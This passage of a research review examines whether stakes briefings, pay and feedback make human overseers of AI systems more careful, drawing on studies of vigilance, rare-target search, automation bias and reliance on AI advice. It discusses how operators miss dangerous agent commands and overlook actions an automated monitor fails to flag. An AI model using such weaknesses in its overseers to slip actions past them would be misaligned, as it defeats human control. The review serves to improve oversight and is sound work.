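Extra effort can make judgement worse by leading people away from a good method. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people to predict from students' grades which of them had won honours, and gave them a simple formula that was right 70% of the time. Unpaid participants mostly used the formula and got 66% right. Those who earned money for correct predictions tended to rely on their own judgement instead, and got 63% right. The difference is small, and Camerer and Hogarth warn that many such findings are disputable and need replication. Very large rewards can also lower performance by making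 people nervous.

Other reviews they summarise reached similar conclusions. Bonner, Young and Hastie found that pay often helped with tasks that need little skill, such as clerical work and spotting typos, but had essentially no benefit in problem-solving. Jenkins and colleagues combined 47 studies, of which 41 measured how much people produced and only six measured how well they did it. Pay usually raised output, but its effects on quality were weak. Many reports that incentives "work" therefore mean only that people do more, and a rater who labels twice as many AI answers with the same error rate is not judging them any better.

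### Telling workers what their work is for

What workers are told can raise their effort without extra pay, and one experiment tested this on work much like AI rating. For *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) posted an image-labelling job on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for short paid tasks. The 2,471 workers, from the United States and India, did not know they were in an experiment. Their job was to click on the exact centre of each of 90 cells in an image, which took about five minutes. They earned 10 cents for the first image and a cent less for each further one, down to 2 cents, and could stop at any time.

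One group learned that they were marking cancerous tumour cells to help medical researchers, who thanked them. A second group heard only that they were marking "objects of interest". A third group heard the same as the second, plus a warning that their labels would be thrown away.

| What workers heard | Finished at least one image | Finished five or more | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour cells, to help researchers | 81% | 46% | +0.7 points (not significant) |
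| "Objects of interest" | 76% | 37% | comparison group |
| "Objects of interest", labels discarded | 72% | 34% | −7.2 points |

Accuracy here is the share of cells that a worker marked within two pixels of the true centre. The tumour message led people to do more work, but their accuracy stayed about the same. The message about discarding the labels significantly reduced accuracy but not output.

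The workers may have had little room to improve, since they already found 91% of the cells on average by a looser standard. Being told that nobody would use the labels removed a reason for the care they were already taking. They probably also inferred that nobody would check the labels, so the experiment can't separate the effect of feeling that the work was pointless from the effect of being unsupervised. Either way, a company whose overseers suspect that nobody acts on their flags might gain more from correcting that belief than from describing the dangers more vividly.

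The accuracy figures leave out workers who gave up before finishing an image, and those workers differed between the groups. The figures also count the cells that people found but not clicks in the wrong place, so they resemble a hit rate without a false-alarm rate. Workers were about 14 points less accurate once they had done more than ten images. Chandler and Kapelner suspect that the people who did so many were hasty from the start. But if fatigue played a part, a message that keeps raters working longer could lower the average quality of their labels.

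The results for output broadly match an earlier laboratory study by Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec, in which undergraduates assembled Lego or searched sheets of random letters. The finding on quality matters most for oversight, but the earlier study doesn't corroborate it because the measure of quality was new.

### Telling staff who could be hurt

Hand washing in a hospital depends almost entirely on effort, because every doctor and nurse knows how to do it. Grant and Hofmann (2011), in *It's Not All About Me*, tested whether a sign could make staff do it more often. They placed one of three signs, chosen at random, above each of 66 soap and gel dispensers in a US hospital. One read "Hand hygiene prevents you from catching diseases". Another replaced "you" with "patients", and the third was the hospital's own slogan, "Gel in, wash out".

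Over two weeks, the share of soap or gel used from dispensers with the patient sign rose from 37% to 54%, but it barely changed for dispensers with the other two signs. Grant and Hofmann suggest that the warning about personal risk failed because medical staff tend to think they are immune. Staff have also skipped washing many times without falling ill. An operator who has approved thousands of harmless requests has had a similar experience, and may need a reminder of who else could be hurt.

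Soap use is an indirect measure, since people may have read one sign and used another dispenser. In a second experiment, trained observers secretly watched staff before and after contact with patients. Four hospital units got the patient sign and four similar units got the personal one. Staff cleaned their hands properly on 81% of occasions at first and 89% later in the units with the patient sign, while the rate stayed at 80% in the others.

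This second result is weaker than it looks. The rise was about 9 points larger in the patient-sign units, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five, even if every observation were independent. Observers recorded only 69 occasions in the personal-sign units after the signs went up. Both experiments followed staff for only two weeks with the signs in place, and Grant and Hofmann note that the effects of such campaigns often fade.

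Even if the effect lasts, it is an effect on whether people take a simple precaution. Washing more often also has almost no equivalent of a false alarm. The signs are therefore better evidence that a briefing could get an operator to open an attachment than that it could help the operator judge the contents.

### Showing radiologists the patient's face

Reading scans requires judgement, and a photograph of the patient can remind a radiologist who bears the consequences. Turner and Hadas-Halpern (2008), in *The Effects of Including a Patient's Photograph to the Radiographic Examination*, added photographs to the CT files of 267 patients who agreed. All 15 radiologists said they felt more empathy and read the scans more meticulously, though no more slowly.

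Three months later, the same radiologists reread 30 of these scans without the photographs. All 30 contained incidental findings, meaning abnormalities unrelated to the reason for the scan. The radiologists did not report them the second time in 80% of cases. (Digital Health's *Patient pictures improve radiologist's care* gives the number of reread scans as 81.) The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds because the researchers had selected scans on which radiologists had already reported something, so the second reading could only match the first or fall short of it, with or without a photograph.

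AuntMinnie's *Pictures add a lot of words to radiologists' reports* (2008) describes a fairer comparison. Turner randomly divided 96 examinations into three groups. Radiologists read 32 with a photograph of the patient and then, three months later, without one. They read 38 in the opposite order and 26 without a photograph both times. Their reports were longer with the photograph in either order. They noted an average of 4.01 incidental findings when they saw the patient's face first and 2.74 without a picture.

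Because the reports changed in both orders, forgetting or boredom can't easily explain the difference. But reporting more findings doesn't necessarily mean reading the scans better. The extra findings could be real problems, harmless oddities or mistakes, and a radiologist who was more willing to mention things would also list more of them. Telling these apart would require a reliable independent diagnosis for each scan.

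Photographs also carry information, unlike a bare warning about harm. Turner and Hadas-Halpern note that some photographs showed suffering or physical signs of disease. In *Impact of patient photos on detection accuracy*, six radiologists were better at detecting feeding tubes when they could see a photograph taken at the same time as the X-ray. ECRI's *Presence of Patient Photographs Helps Radiologists Identify Mismatched Images* (2013) describes an experiment in which photographs helped radiologists notice that two X-rays came from different people. The information in the photographs could explain both improvements without any extra motivation.

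A patient's photograph can also draw attention away from the X-ray. *Impact of patient photographs on radiologists visual search of chest radiographs* tracked the eyes of ten radiologists and found that they looked at the photograph about four times per search. They took no longer overall than without it, so they spent less time looking at the X-ray.

A much larger study, *Patient Photograph Association With Radiologist Recommendations for Additional Imaging* (2024), covers a year of head and neck scans across a multi-hospital health system. According to Radiology Business' *Does placing a patient's photograph in the EHR influence radiologist behavior?*, radiologists were 15% less likely to recommend further imaging when the patient's record included a photograph. In Turner's study, photographs led to more recommendations, although AuntMinnie describes those as recommendations for treatment.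 The later study didn't assign photographs at random, so patients with and without them may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Still, its result doesn't support the idea that seeing a face simply makes radiologists more cautious.

### Which kinds of oversight gain from effort

Effort is most likely to help when careful reading would be enough for an overseer to spot the fault. Anthropic's vendor test, in which most people approved a plainly dangerous command, looks like an example. Many of those who approved it presumably didn't read it or didn't think about what it would do. A briefing that got them to read carefully could prevent some of those mistakes, at least while its effect lasted.

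By contrast, suppose a rater is checking an AI model's answer to the mammogram question, which wrongly puts the woman's chance of cancer at 80%. Most of the Nairobi students made the same kind of mistake, whichever bonus they could earn. A rater who shares the mistake will work through the question carefully, arrive at a similar figure and approve the answer. Knowing that patients will act on the answer may worry the rater, but it doesn't help them see the error.

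Changing the task can improve judgment when more motivation doesn't. A rater who sees the mammogram problem in counts of women is more likely to spot the mistake. Similarly, reviewers in the invoice study told good requests from bad ones more accurately when they saw what the agent had done. A clearer display may also turn a skill-limited task into an effort-limited one, because careful reading then gives the overseer useful information.

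An organisation can find out which kind of task it has by planting known faults in a sample of cases. It could offer randomly chosen overseers plenty of time and a good reward for telling faulty cases from sound ones, then compare them with colleagues working as usual. If the first group catches many more faults without raising more false alarms, carelessness was a large part of the problem. Faults that both groups miss call for training, better evidence or a different overseer.

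## Whether stakes keep attention up in long monitoring tasks

Attention tends to slip as a monitoring task goes on, so an operator who has been warned about serious harm may still read the first request closely and barely glance at the three-hundredth. People also miss more faults when faults are rare, even if they have just started work.

### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. He had air force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) reports that performance dropped after 30 minutes and that Mackworth recommended limiting such shifts to 30 minutes.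 Researchers call this drop the vigilance decrement.

Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate it, but that urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect. This is discouraging for stakes briefings, although a briefing, unlike a plea for attention, gives people a reason to be attentive.

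Observers who report fewer signals late in a session may have lost sensitivity, raised their threshold for reporting one, or stopped looking for a while. Reviews in the 1970s found that the threshold rose consistently while sensitivity usually held steady, but a 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that sensitivity fell in most of them.

Klein and Feltmate warn that some of those falls in sensitivity may not be real. Observers in these tasks raise very few false alarms, so when they become more reluctant to report anything, hits fall but false alarms can barely fall. The calculation then shows a loss of sensitivity when only the threshold has moved. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) cites recent work by McCarley and colleagues that found changes in threshold, lapses and guessing but not in sensitivity. A briefing is more likely to help with a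 change in threshold than with a loss of sensitivity, since people can change their threshold at will.

### Why attention slips

One explanation for why detection declines during long monitoring tasks is that monitoring uses up a limited supply of mental resources, which only rest restores. The evidence for this is that performance falls faster on harder tasks and that people report feeling stressed and tired afterwards. If so, a briefing on the stakes at the start of a shift could lead an overseer to put in more effort and catch more faults throughout, but their detection rate would still fall just as quickly. It might even fall faster, because the extra effort would drain the supply sooner.

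A second explanation is that people's minds wander because monitoring is monotonous. If so, a briefing could help for as long as it kept the overseer interested. But it wouldn't make the work itself less dull, so the benefit would probably fade.

The opportunity-cost account holds that people's attention drifts because other uses of it, such as planning the evening, come to seem more worthwhile than the task, not because it runs out. A briefing on the stakes could therefore slow the decline in attention if the overseer kept believing that careful checking was worth it. Hours without a fault could erode that belief.

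An experiment by Hopstaken and colleagues counts against the idea that mental resources simply run out. Participants' performance declined over two hours of work but recovered when the researchers offered them a reward. If the resources had been gone, the offer should not have helped. Lupiáñez and colleagues conclude that no single theory accounts for the whole decline.

Expectations may matter too. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies which suggests that observers start out expecting too many signals and report fewer as they learn how rare signals are. A frightening briefing might make an overseer expect frequent faults, but a few hours of harmless requests would correct that expectation.

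### Paying people to stay attentive

A reward or a briefing can raise the detection rate throughout a task, slow its decline, or do both. Suppose an overseer catches 80% of faults in the first hour and 60% in the fourth. If the rates rise to 90% and 70%, the overseer catches more faults in both hours, but the rate still drops by 20 percentage points. If only the fourth-hour rate rises, to 75%, the drop shrinks to 5 points.

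Esterman, Grosso and colleagues (2016) separated these effects in *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*. Participants saw photographs that changed about every 0.8 seconds. They had to press a button for city scenes but not for mountain scenes, which made up 10% of the pictures. In an earlier study by the same group, rewards for good performance had raised overall accuracy, but accuracy still fell as fast as it did without rewards.

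The researchers suspected that this was because participants had less left to win or lose as the session went on, so they compared two ways of putting $18 at risk. In one, participants lost 25 cents for each mistake on a mountain. In the other, they lost all $18 if they pressed for one mountain marked with a green border. Participants believed this mountain could appear at any time, but it always came after ten minutes, so the full amount stayed at stake until then. Each of the four groups had 18 people, one of whom the researchers later excluded.

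| First session | Change in d′ per minute | Second session | Change in d′ per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small losses | −0.08 | One large loss | −0.01 |
| One large loss | −0.11 | Small losses | −0.07 |
| No money at stake | −0.11 | One large loss | 0.00 |
| One large loss | −0.03 | One large loss | +0.02 |

The threat of one large loss removed the decline in accuracy whenever it came in the second session. When it came in the first session, accuracy still declined in one group, and another group showed only a small, statistically unreliable decline. Esterman and colleagues suggest that people may need practice before motivation can keep their attention steady.

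An overseer who could let through a disastrous action at any moment is in a similar position to someone who could lose the $18. But the participants knew that the decisive picture would come within minutes and that a mistake would cost them their own money. An overseer may wait weeks for a serious fault, and the harm may fall on other people.

Other rewards have had mixed results. Robison offered students money or early release from the experiment. Neither affected their performance, though those who could leave early reported more motivation and less mind-wandering. The University of Texas at Arlington (UTA, 2021) also reported that such incentives did little in research by Robison and colleagues, and that performance declined in every experiment. But Garner, Shuman and Robison (2024), in *Piece-Rate Time-Based Incentives Improve Sustained Attention*, told participants that the length of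 the experiment would depend partly on their performance, and their reactions slowed less over time than those of a control group. Awarding points in a reaction-time game also made performance decline less steeply (Robison and Nguyen, 2023).

Regular feedback can help keep attention up without any reward. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026), 595 students watched for a zero among similar-looking letters that flashed up for 40 milliseconds. Over nine minutes, the control group got clearly worse at telling the zero from the letters. Students who saw an accuracy score after each block did about as well at the end as at the start, partly because they improved after the first score. Feedback also slowed the decline in an 18-minute version with 99 students.

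A third experiment, with 281 students at another university, found no benefit from feedback. These students performed better than the earlier groups, and the researchers suspected that differences between the groups explained the result. The students rated their motivation three times, and it was lower at the end than at the start, with or without feedback. If motivation can fade within 18 minutes, a briefing at the start of a shift is unlikely to sustain it for hours.

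### Experts who work at their own pace

The decline seen in laboratories doesn't always appear at work. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed breast scans from 1,069,566 women, each read by two of 360 experts. The share of cancers that the experts found did not change over 200 cases read without a break of at least 20 minutes. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% by the 200th case, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. Their time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55.

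Easier cases later in the session probably don't explain this. In half of the data, the two experts read the same cases in opposite orders, and both recalled fewer women as they went on. But a similar study of 610,104 women in Norway found that cancer detection fell slightly, by about 5% over the first 100 cases, while false alarms fell by 19%. The experts in both countries may have become more reluctant to recall women, with a larger rise in missed cancers in Norway.

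These experts know that a missed cancer can kill, which may help them stay attentive. The studies can't show whether it does, because every reader knew the stakes. The task itself may matter more. Mackworth's signals disappeared quickly, whereas a scan stays on the screen until the reader moves on. According to Klein and Feltmate, the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when signals stay visible.

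An approval request also stays open until the operator answers it, so an operator who sets the pace may resemble the breast-scan readers. Watching an agent's actions scroll past is more like Mackworth's task.

### Why searchers miss rare faults

People who set the pace of a task are still prone to the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, as reported in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025).

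*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, by Peltier and Becker, reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of rare targets. It gives miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Rarity may not explain all of the professionals' misses, since tumours and hidden weapons can be hard to see however often they appear.

When targets are rare, people give up searching sooner and need more evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large rise in the threshold for reporting a target but no reliable change in sensitivity. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average may be too high, but its direction is hardly in doubt.

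A higher threshold can be correct, since the rule for ideal thresholds requires stronger evidence when faults are rarer. If faults go from half of all cases to one in a hundred, keeping the old threshold makes sense only if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. A miss may well be that much worse in cancer screening or the approval of dangerous commands. A stakes briefing could then correct a threshold that accounts for how rare faults are but not for how much harm they do.

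### Payoffs, feedback and warnings

Researchers have partly offset the effect with payoffs. When Navalpakkam and colleagues rewarded correct answers and penalised misses, rarity harmed detection less. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, by Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned more than common ones. But when reward and frequency favoured different targets, frequency had the stronger effect.

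Wolfe and colleagues tried seven other remedies, including forcing people to answer more slowly. Peltier and Becker write that only one increased detection of rare targets. In that one, people had short bursts with common targets and feedback on each answer, followed by longer periods with rare targets and no feedback. The bursts probably made people expect more targets, and they also led to more false alarms.

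When targets are rare, feedback on every answer can make people less willing to report one. Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold for reporting a target rose more in studies that gave such feedback than in studies that gave none. Most of the feedback confirms that no target was there, so people learn to expect none.

Kunar and colleagues came closest to testing a stakes briefing. In five experiments, each with 20 people per group, participants without medical training searched 500 images, 20 of which contained a target. One experiment compared a neutral passage about breast screening with a more emotive one, which described the harm done by wrong diagnoses, called careful searching "vital" and said the research might help save lives.

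| What participants received | Search task | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotive passage about the stakes | Mammograms | Fewer | No clear change |
| Statement of importance and a signed pledge to do their best | Mammograms | No clear change | No clear change |
| The same statement and pledge | Letters | Fewer | No clear change |
| False feedback that they missed too many cancers | Mammograms | Fewer | More |
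| False feedback that they made too many errors of both kinds | Mammograms | No clear change | More |

The average person who read the emotive passage missed fewer cancers than about 80% of those who read the neutral one. Kunar and colleagues attribute this to a lower threshold for reporting cancer, since sensitivity did not differ reliably between the groups. But readers of the emotive passage took longer to decide that an image was clear, and a modest gain in sensitivity could easily go undetected in groups of 20.

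The result needs to be replicated. The statement that went with the pledge also said that finding rare targets such as cancers was very important. It improved sensitivity for people searching for a letter T among Ls but didn't help people searching mammograms. One possible reason for the difference is that people already think cancer is important but don't think that of a letter search. Kunar and colleagues report only averages over the whole session, so it isn't clear whether the benefit lasted to the end.

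### What an automated monitor does to attention

Many overseers have software that points out possible problems, which changes what they watch. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flying task. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map for 100 events that needed a response. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do, but it failed to announce six.

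Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six events on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84, because the aid was usually right. It gave wrong instructions six times, and they followed 3.92 of those instructions on average.

Too much trust in the aid doesn't seem to explain this. The researchers had told the students that the aid could miss events and that the gauges were always accurate. On average, the students even underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. They still didn't check the gauges often enough. The experiment did not vary the stakes, so it can't show whether a warning about harm would have made them check more.

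### One bad action in several hundred

Suppose an operator reviews 400 actions a day, one of which is harmful, and can tell harmful actions from harmless ones with a d′ of 1.5. If the operator refuses 3% of the harmless actions, the chance of catching the harmful one is about 35%. If a briefing lowers the operator's threshold for refusal so that they refuse 10% of the harmless actions, that chance rises to about 59%, but they refuse about 40 harmless actions a day instead of 12. Catching each additional harmful action therefore requires roughly 120 more needless refusals, which is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 120 times as bad as a needless refusal.

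A briefing that made the operator look longer could do better. If closer reading raised d′ from 1.5 to 2, the operator would catch about 55% of harmful actions while still refusing only 3% of harmless ones. The letter search suggests that a reminder of the stakes can sometimes do this. A briefing could therefore do the most good, with the least downside, by keeping the operator from giving up too soon.

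Either change is harder to sustain. Nearly every action the operator refuses will turn out to be harmless, and if colleagues say so each time, the operator will tend to raise the threshold again. The rarity of faults may also partly explain why most testers in Anthropic's vendor test approved the one dangerous command they met, and a warning doesn't make faults more common.

An operator working with an automated monitor may concentrate on the actions it flags. A briefing that describes only the harm could make the operator study the flagged actions more closely but still overlook the rest. To catch what the monitor misses, the operator has to know that unflagged actions need checking and have time to check them.

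## What higher stakes do to reliance on AI advice

Many overseers see an AI system's recommendation while they decide. A warning about serious harm might lead them to check the recommendation and reject it when it is wrong. It might also make them doubt their own judgement and follow the AI because that feels safer. Few experiments have raised the stakes for people who had AI advice, and their results conflict.

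### Two measures of reliance

Johnson and Haduong and Smith both record people's answers before and after the advice, and calculate two ratios from the cases of initial disagreement:

Relative AI reliance = initial errors the person corrects after right advice ÷ all initial errors where the AI was right

Relative self-reliance = correct initial answers the person keeps despite wrong advice ÷ all correct initial answers where the AI was wrong

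Suppose a rater starts with the wrong answer in ten cases where the AI is right, and switches to the AI's answer in six. The rater's relative AI reliance is 0.6. In ten other cases the rater starts with the right answer and the AI is wrong, and the rater keeps the right answer in four, so relative self-reliance is 0.4. Higher is better on both measures, but someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. A change in one measure is therefore hard to interpret without the other.

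| Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | People tell right advice from wrong better |
| Rises | Falls | People follow the AI more readily |
| Falls | Rises | People stick to their own answers more readily |
| Falls | Falls | People tell right advice from wrong less well |

The first and last rows resemble changes in sensitivity, and the middle two resemble changes in threshold. Neither ratio measures whether people's first answers improve, so both may stay the same even if a warning makes raters more careful from the start and reduces their initial errors. Studies therefore need to report final accuracy as well.

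### Longer decisions and more deference

Johnson expected people to use advice better when mistakes seemed serious. The 52 participants in the analysis first diagnosed creatures from 40 simulated X-rays without AI advice. A creature had the disease if its X-ray showed at least two symptoms from a list. Participants then diagnosed the same X-rays in a different order, with advice from an AI that was right about 28 of them.

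The high-stakes group, with the alarming description and the larger bonus, had 28 people, and the low-stakes group had 24.

With AI advice, the high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis (d = 0.44, a little under half a standard deviation) but was no more accurate. It also overrelied more, giving more wrong diagnoses when the AI was wrong (r = 0.27, a small to medium effect). Its median relative AI reliance was higher than the low-stakes group's (0.67 versus 0.61) and its median relative self-reliance was lower (0.33 versus 0.42), which suggests that it was more ready to follow the AI. Both groups nonetheless reported the same median trust in the AI.

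The bonus rules make this more surprising. Someone who always followed the AI would have scored 70%, enough to earn part of the low-stakes bonus but none of the high-stakes one. People in the high-stakes group had to beat the AI to earn any bonus, yet they relied on it more. They could also have learned its limits during practice, when it got 6 of the 20 X-rays wrong and Johnson showed them the right answers.

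The evidence is fragile, though. With 52 people, an effect of r = 0.27 is right at the usual cut-off for statistical significance, and the difference in relative self-reliance just missed it (p = 0.054). Johnson reports that the difference in decision time was also significant, but a difference of 0.44 standard deviations between groups of this size would normally give a p-value of about 0.12. The overreliance score is based on only 12 X-rays per person. Some changes of mind may also have had nothing to do with the AI, since people can judge the same image differently on a second look, and the study had no comparison group that looked twice without advice.

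If the effect is real, its cause is unclear. Both groups rated the task as equally important, so the larger bonus or stricter accuracy target may have mattered more than any belief about the disease. A 90% target could by itself persuade people that they won't succeed alone.

Part of the explanation could also be that an alarming story about a disease gives people a reason to diagnose it on weaker evidence. They would then follow the AI more often when it wrongly reported the disease, and less often when it wrongly reported good health. Johnson's measure of overreliance combines both kinds of error.

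### What the extra time was worth

Johnson also examined whether slower decisions were better. For cases where a person's first diagnosis differed from the AI's, Johnson estimated how the odds of a good outcome changed when a decision took one standard deviation longer. Each high-stakes figure below is Johnson's estimate for the effect of time multiplied by the estimate for how high stakes changed that effect.

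| Outcome | Odds multiplied by, low stakes | Odds multiplied by, high stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Switching to right advice after an initial error | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Keeping a right diagnosis despite wrong advice | 3.09 | 0.99 |

In the low-stakes group, people who took longer tended to keep their own diagnosis, whether it was right or wrong. This hurt them when the AI was right and helped them when the AI was wrong. In the high-stakes group, taking longer made almost no difference to whether they kept a correct diagnosis.

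Johnson says the high-stakes participants deferred more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated. The estimates support only the weaker conclusion that extra time stopped protecting people from wrong advice. They are also imprecise, with a 95% interval for the low-stakes group that runs from almost no benefit to a sevenfold increase in the odds. Only the second row shows a clear difference between the groups.

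Johnson also did not control how long people took, so slow decisions may reflect hard cases. Low-stakes participants may have taken longer mostly when they had noticed something the AI had missed, while high-stakes participants took longer over everything.

Johnson argues that people deferred under pressure because they found the images too complex to be sure of their own diagnoses. Sharing responsibility with the machine may have added to the effect.

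### A penalty for each mistake

Haduong and Smith's study tests the effect of money separately from any story about harm. The first version, from 2024, found that higher stakes improved people's use of AI advice. The August 2025 revision, with 302 participants, mostly found the opposite, so the original result is no longer good evidence that raising the stakes helps.

In the revised study, each person judged 24 hotel reviews, both before and after seeing the AI's advice. For eight reviews they could only gain money, and for another eight they also lost 80 cents per mistake. The remaining eight had a 30-second limit, which did more harm than the penalty.

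The task gave people little basis for judging the reviews. Humans spot fake reviews about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Haduong and Smith also chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them. At 55% accuracy, a person would earn about 27 cents per review without the penalty and lose about 8 cents per review with it.

One group saw only the AI's verdict. A second also saw the words in the review that had most influenced the verdict, and a third read a short justification by ChatGPT. The penalty had different effects in the three groups:

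| What came with the verdict | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Little change | Down about 6% |
| Highlighted words | Up | No change |
| ChatGPT's justification | Down about 5% | Down about 8% |

Only the 8% fall was statistically reliable after correction for multiple tests. Each person's score was also very noisy. Four of the eight reviews with a penalty came with wrong advice, and people would have got about two of those four right at first, so a typical person's relative self-reliance under the penalty depended on about two decisions.

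With the penalty, people who read ChatGPT's justifications became less likely to accept right advice and less likely to resist wrong advice, which suggests that they told the two apart less well. The justifications had improved people's use of the advice when there was no penalty, but the penalty cancelled this benefit. The justifications were a poor guide to the truth anyway, because Haduong and Smith gave ChatGPT a verdict and asked it to explain why the review deserved it, and ChatGPT could have defended the opposite verdict just as fluently.

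When a mistake would cost them money, people spent 40% longer on their first answer but only 10% longer considering the advice. Most of the extra effort therefore went into rereading the review before they knew what the AI had concluded, and their final accuracy hardly changed.

Haduong and Smith's overall statistical model links pressure to lower self-reliance and accuracy. But it combines the penalty and the time limit into one variable, so it can't isolate the penalty's effect.

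Ten participants reported relying on the AI after its advice matched their own first few answers. Since both their answers and the advice were close to chance, early agreement was almost no evidence that the AI was accurate, and they had no feedback to correct the impression. An overseer who rarely learns how past decisions turned out could make the same mistake, and a warning about the stakes would not reveal it.

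### A bonus that reduced overreliance

An earlier experiment found that raising the stakes reduced overreliance on AI. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had people find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI that was usually right suggested an exit. The researchers measured overreliance by how often people accepted the AI's suggestion when it was wrong.

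They argue that overreliance is often a choice. People weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they gain by getting it right, and accept the AI's answer when checking doesn't seem worth it. For example, people seldom send an automatic reply to an important email from their boss, because a bad reply could have serious consequences and reading the reply first takes only a moment.

In the fourth of their five studies, 114 people solved large mazes of 50 by 50 squares. They earned 1 cent for each correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. Half of the participants saw only the AI's suggested exit. The rest also saw its proposed route marked on the maze, and the route passed through a wall when the AI was wrong.

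People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was fifty times larger, at 50 cents. The marked route, which made the advice easier to check, also reduced overreliance. Its estimated effect was more than twice that of the larger bonus (2.47 against 0.93 on the scale of the statistical models).

The other studies support this point about the effort of checking. Marking the route reduced overreliance in large mazes but made no clear difference in small and medium ones, which people could solve fairly easily themselves. Written directions such as "left, up, right" didn't help, because following them was hard work. When the researchers turned the route blue after it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. People were also willing to give up credits for easier checking. In the fifth study, they gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 to work with marked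 routes than with written directions.

The bonus result is based on only about two wrong suggestions per person at each level of pay. Everyone did mazes at both levels, so some people may have saved their effort for the 50-cent mazes and been careless with the 1-cent ones, which could explain part of the difference. The researchers tested the bonus and the marked route separately, so their results don't show whether the bonus worked better when checking was easy.

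Anyone can also check whether a maze's exit is right by tracing the route to the end. Much AI oversight has no such check. For example, studying a hotel review for longer does not give a person that kind of certainty.

### When following a worse adviser makes sense

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, turn the idea of weighing effort against reward into a formula. Let P_AI be the chance that the AI is right and P_H the chance that the person would be right after working the case out alone. A right answer brings a reward γ, a wrong one costs β, and working the case out takes effort worth λ. Accepting the AI's answer takes no effort. The person does best by accepting it when:

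P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

Suppose a reviewer would be right 90% of the time and the AI is right 85% of the time. A right answer is worth $10 to the reviewer, a wrong one costs $40, and working the case out takes $5 worth of effort. A right answer therefore leaves the reviewer $50 better off than a wrong one, so saving the effort makes up for a loss of 5/50, or 10 percentage points, in accuracy. The reviewer should accept the advice of any AI that is right at least 80% of the time. Accepting this AI's advice is sensible for the reviewer even though the AI is less accurate, but it may be bad for the people affected.

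If the reward and the cost both grow tenfold, the last term shrinks to 1 percentage point. The AI would now have to be right 89% of the time, so the reviewer should do the work. On this account, telling overseers the stakes should reduce overreliance if it makes them care more about the outcome.

Under the formula, a reviewer who would be right only 80% of the time should follow an AI that is right 85% of the time, whatever the stakes. Caring more about the answer helps only if effort would make the reviewer more accurate than the AI.

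In this model, higher stakes never make people follow the AI more, because the last term shrinks towards zero but cannot change sign. So if Johnson's result is real, something outside the model must have changed. The high-stakes participants may have become less confident in their own diagnoses, which means a lower estimate of P_H. They may also have wanted to avoid being the only one at fault, a motive the model leaves out.

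Holstein and colleagues tested a way of paying people to think for themselves. They gave 180 people five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted photographs, either by accepting the AI's label or choosing their own. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. A second earned 3 pence for each correct answer, plus another 3 pence if they had chosen the label themselves. A third earned 3 pence for each correct answer, plus another 6 pence if they had chosen the label themselves and the AI was unsure. People in every group could earn at most £1.80, so the experiment changed what the money rewarded while keeping the stakes the same.

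| Payment | Accepted the AI's label outright | Overall accuracy | Accuracy where people usually beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 50.5% | 64.3% | 49.9% |
| Bonus for every independent answer | 13.0% | 63.2% | 48.2% |
| Bonus only where the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 57.3% |

The bonuses clearly changed how often people accepted the AI's label, but it is doubtful that they affected accuracy. Although the paper reports the accuracy differences as statistically significant, the overall differences are only about a tenth of a standard deviation, and groups of 60 would often differ that much by chance. Even the 7-point gain in the bottom right of the table, a quarter of a standard deviation, would not be significant in an ordinary comparison of two groups that size.

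Much of the apparent independence was also fake. In the group with a bonus for every independent answer, people often chose to solve the task themselves and then entered the AI's label anyway. The rate was 45%, compared with 17% in the group without a bonus. Some said they did it for the money. An organisation that counts how often its overseers disagree with the AI, or how often they open the evidence, could likewise get more of that behaviour without better decisions.

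### Bonuses that made little difference

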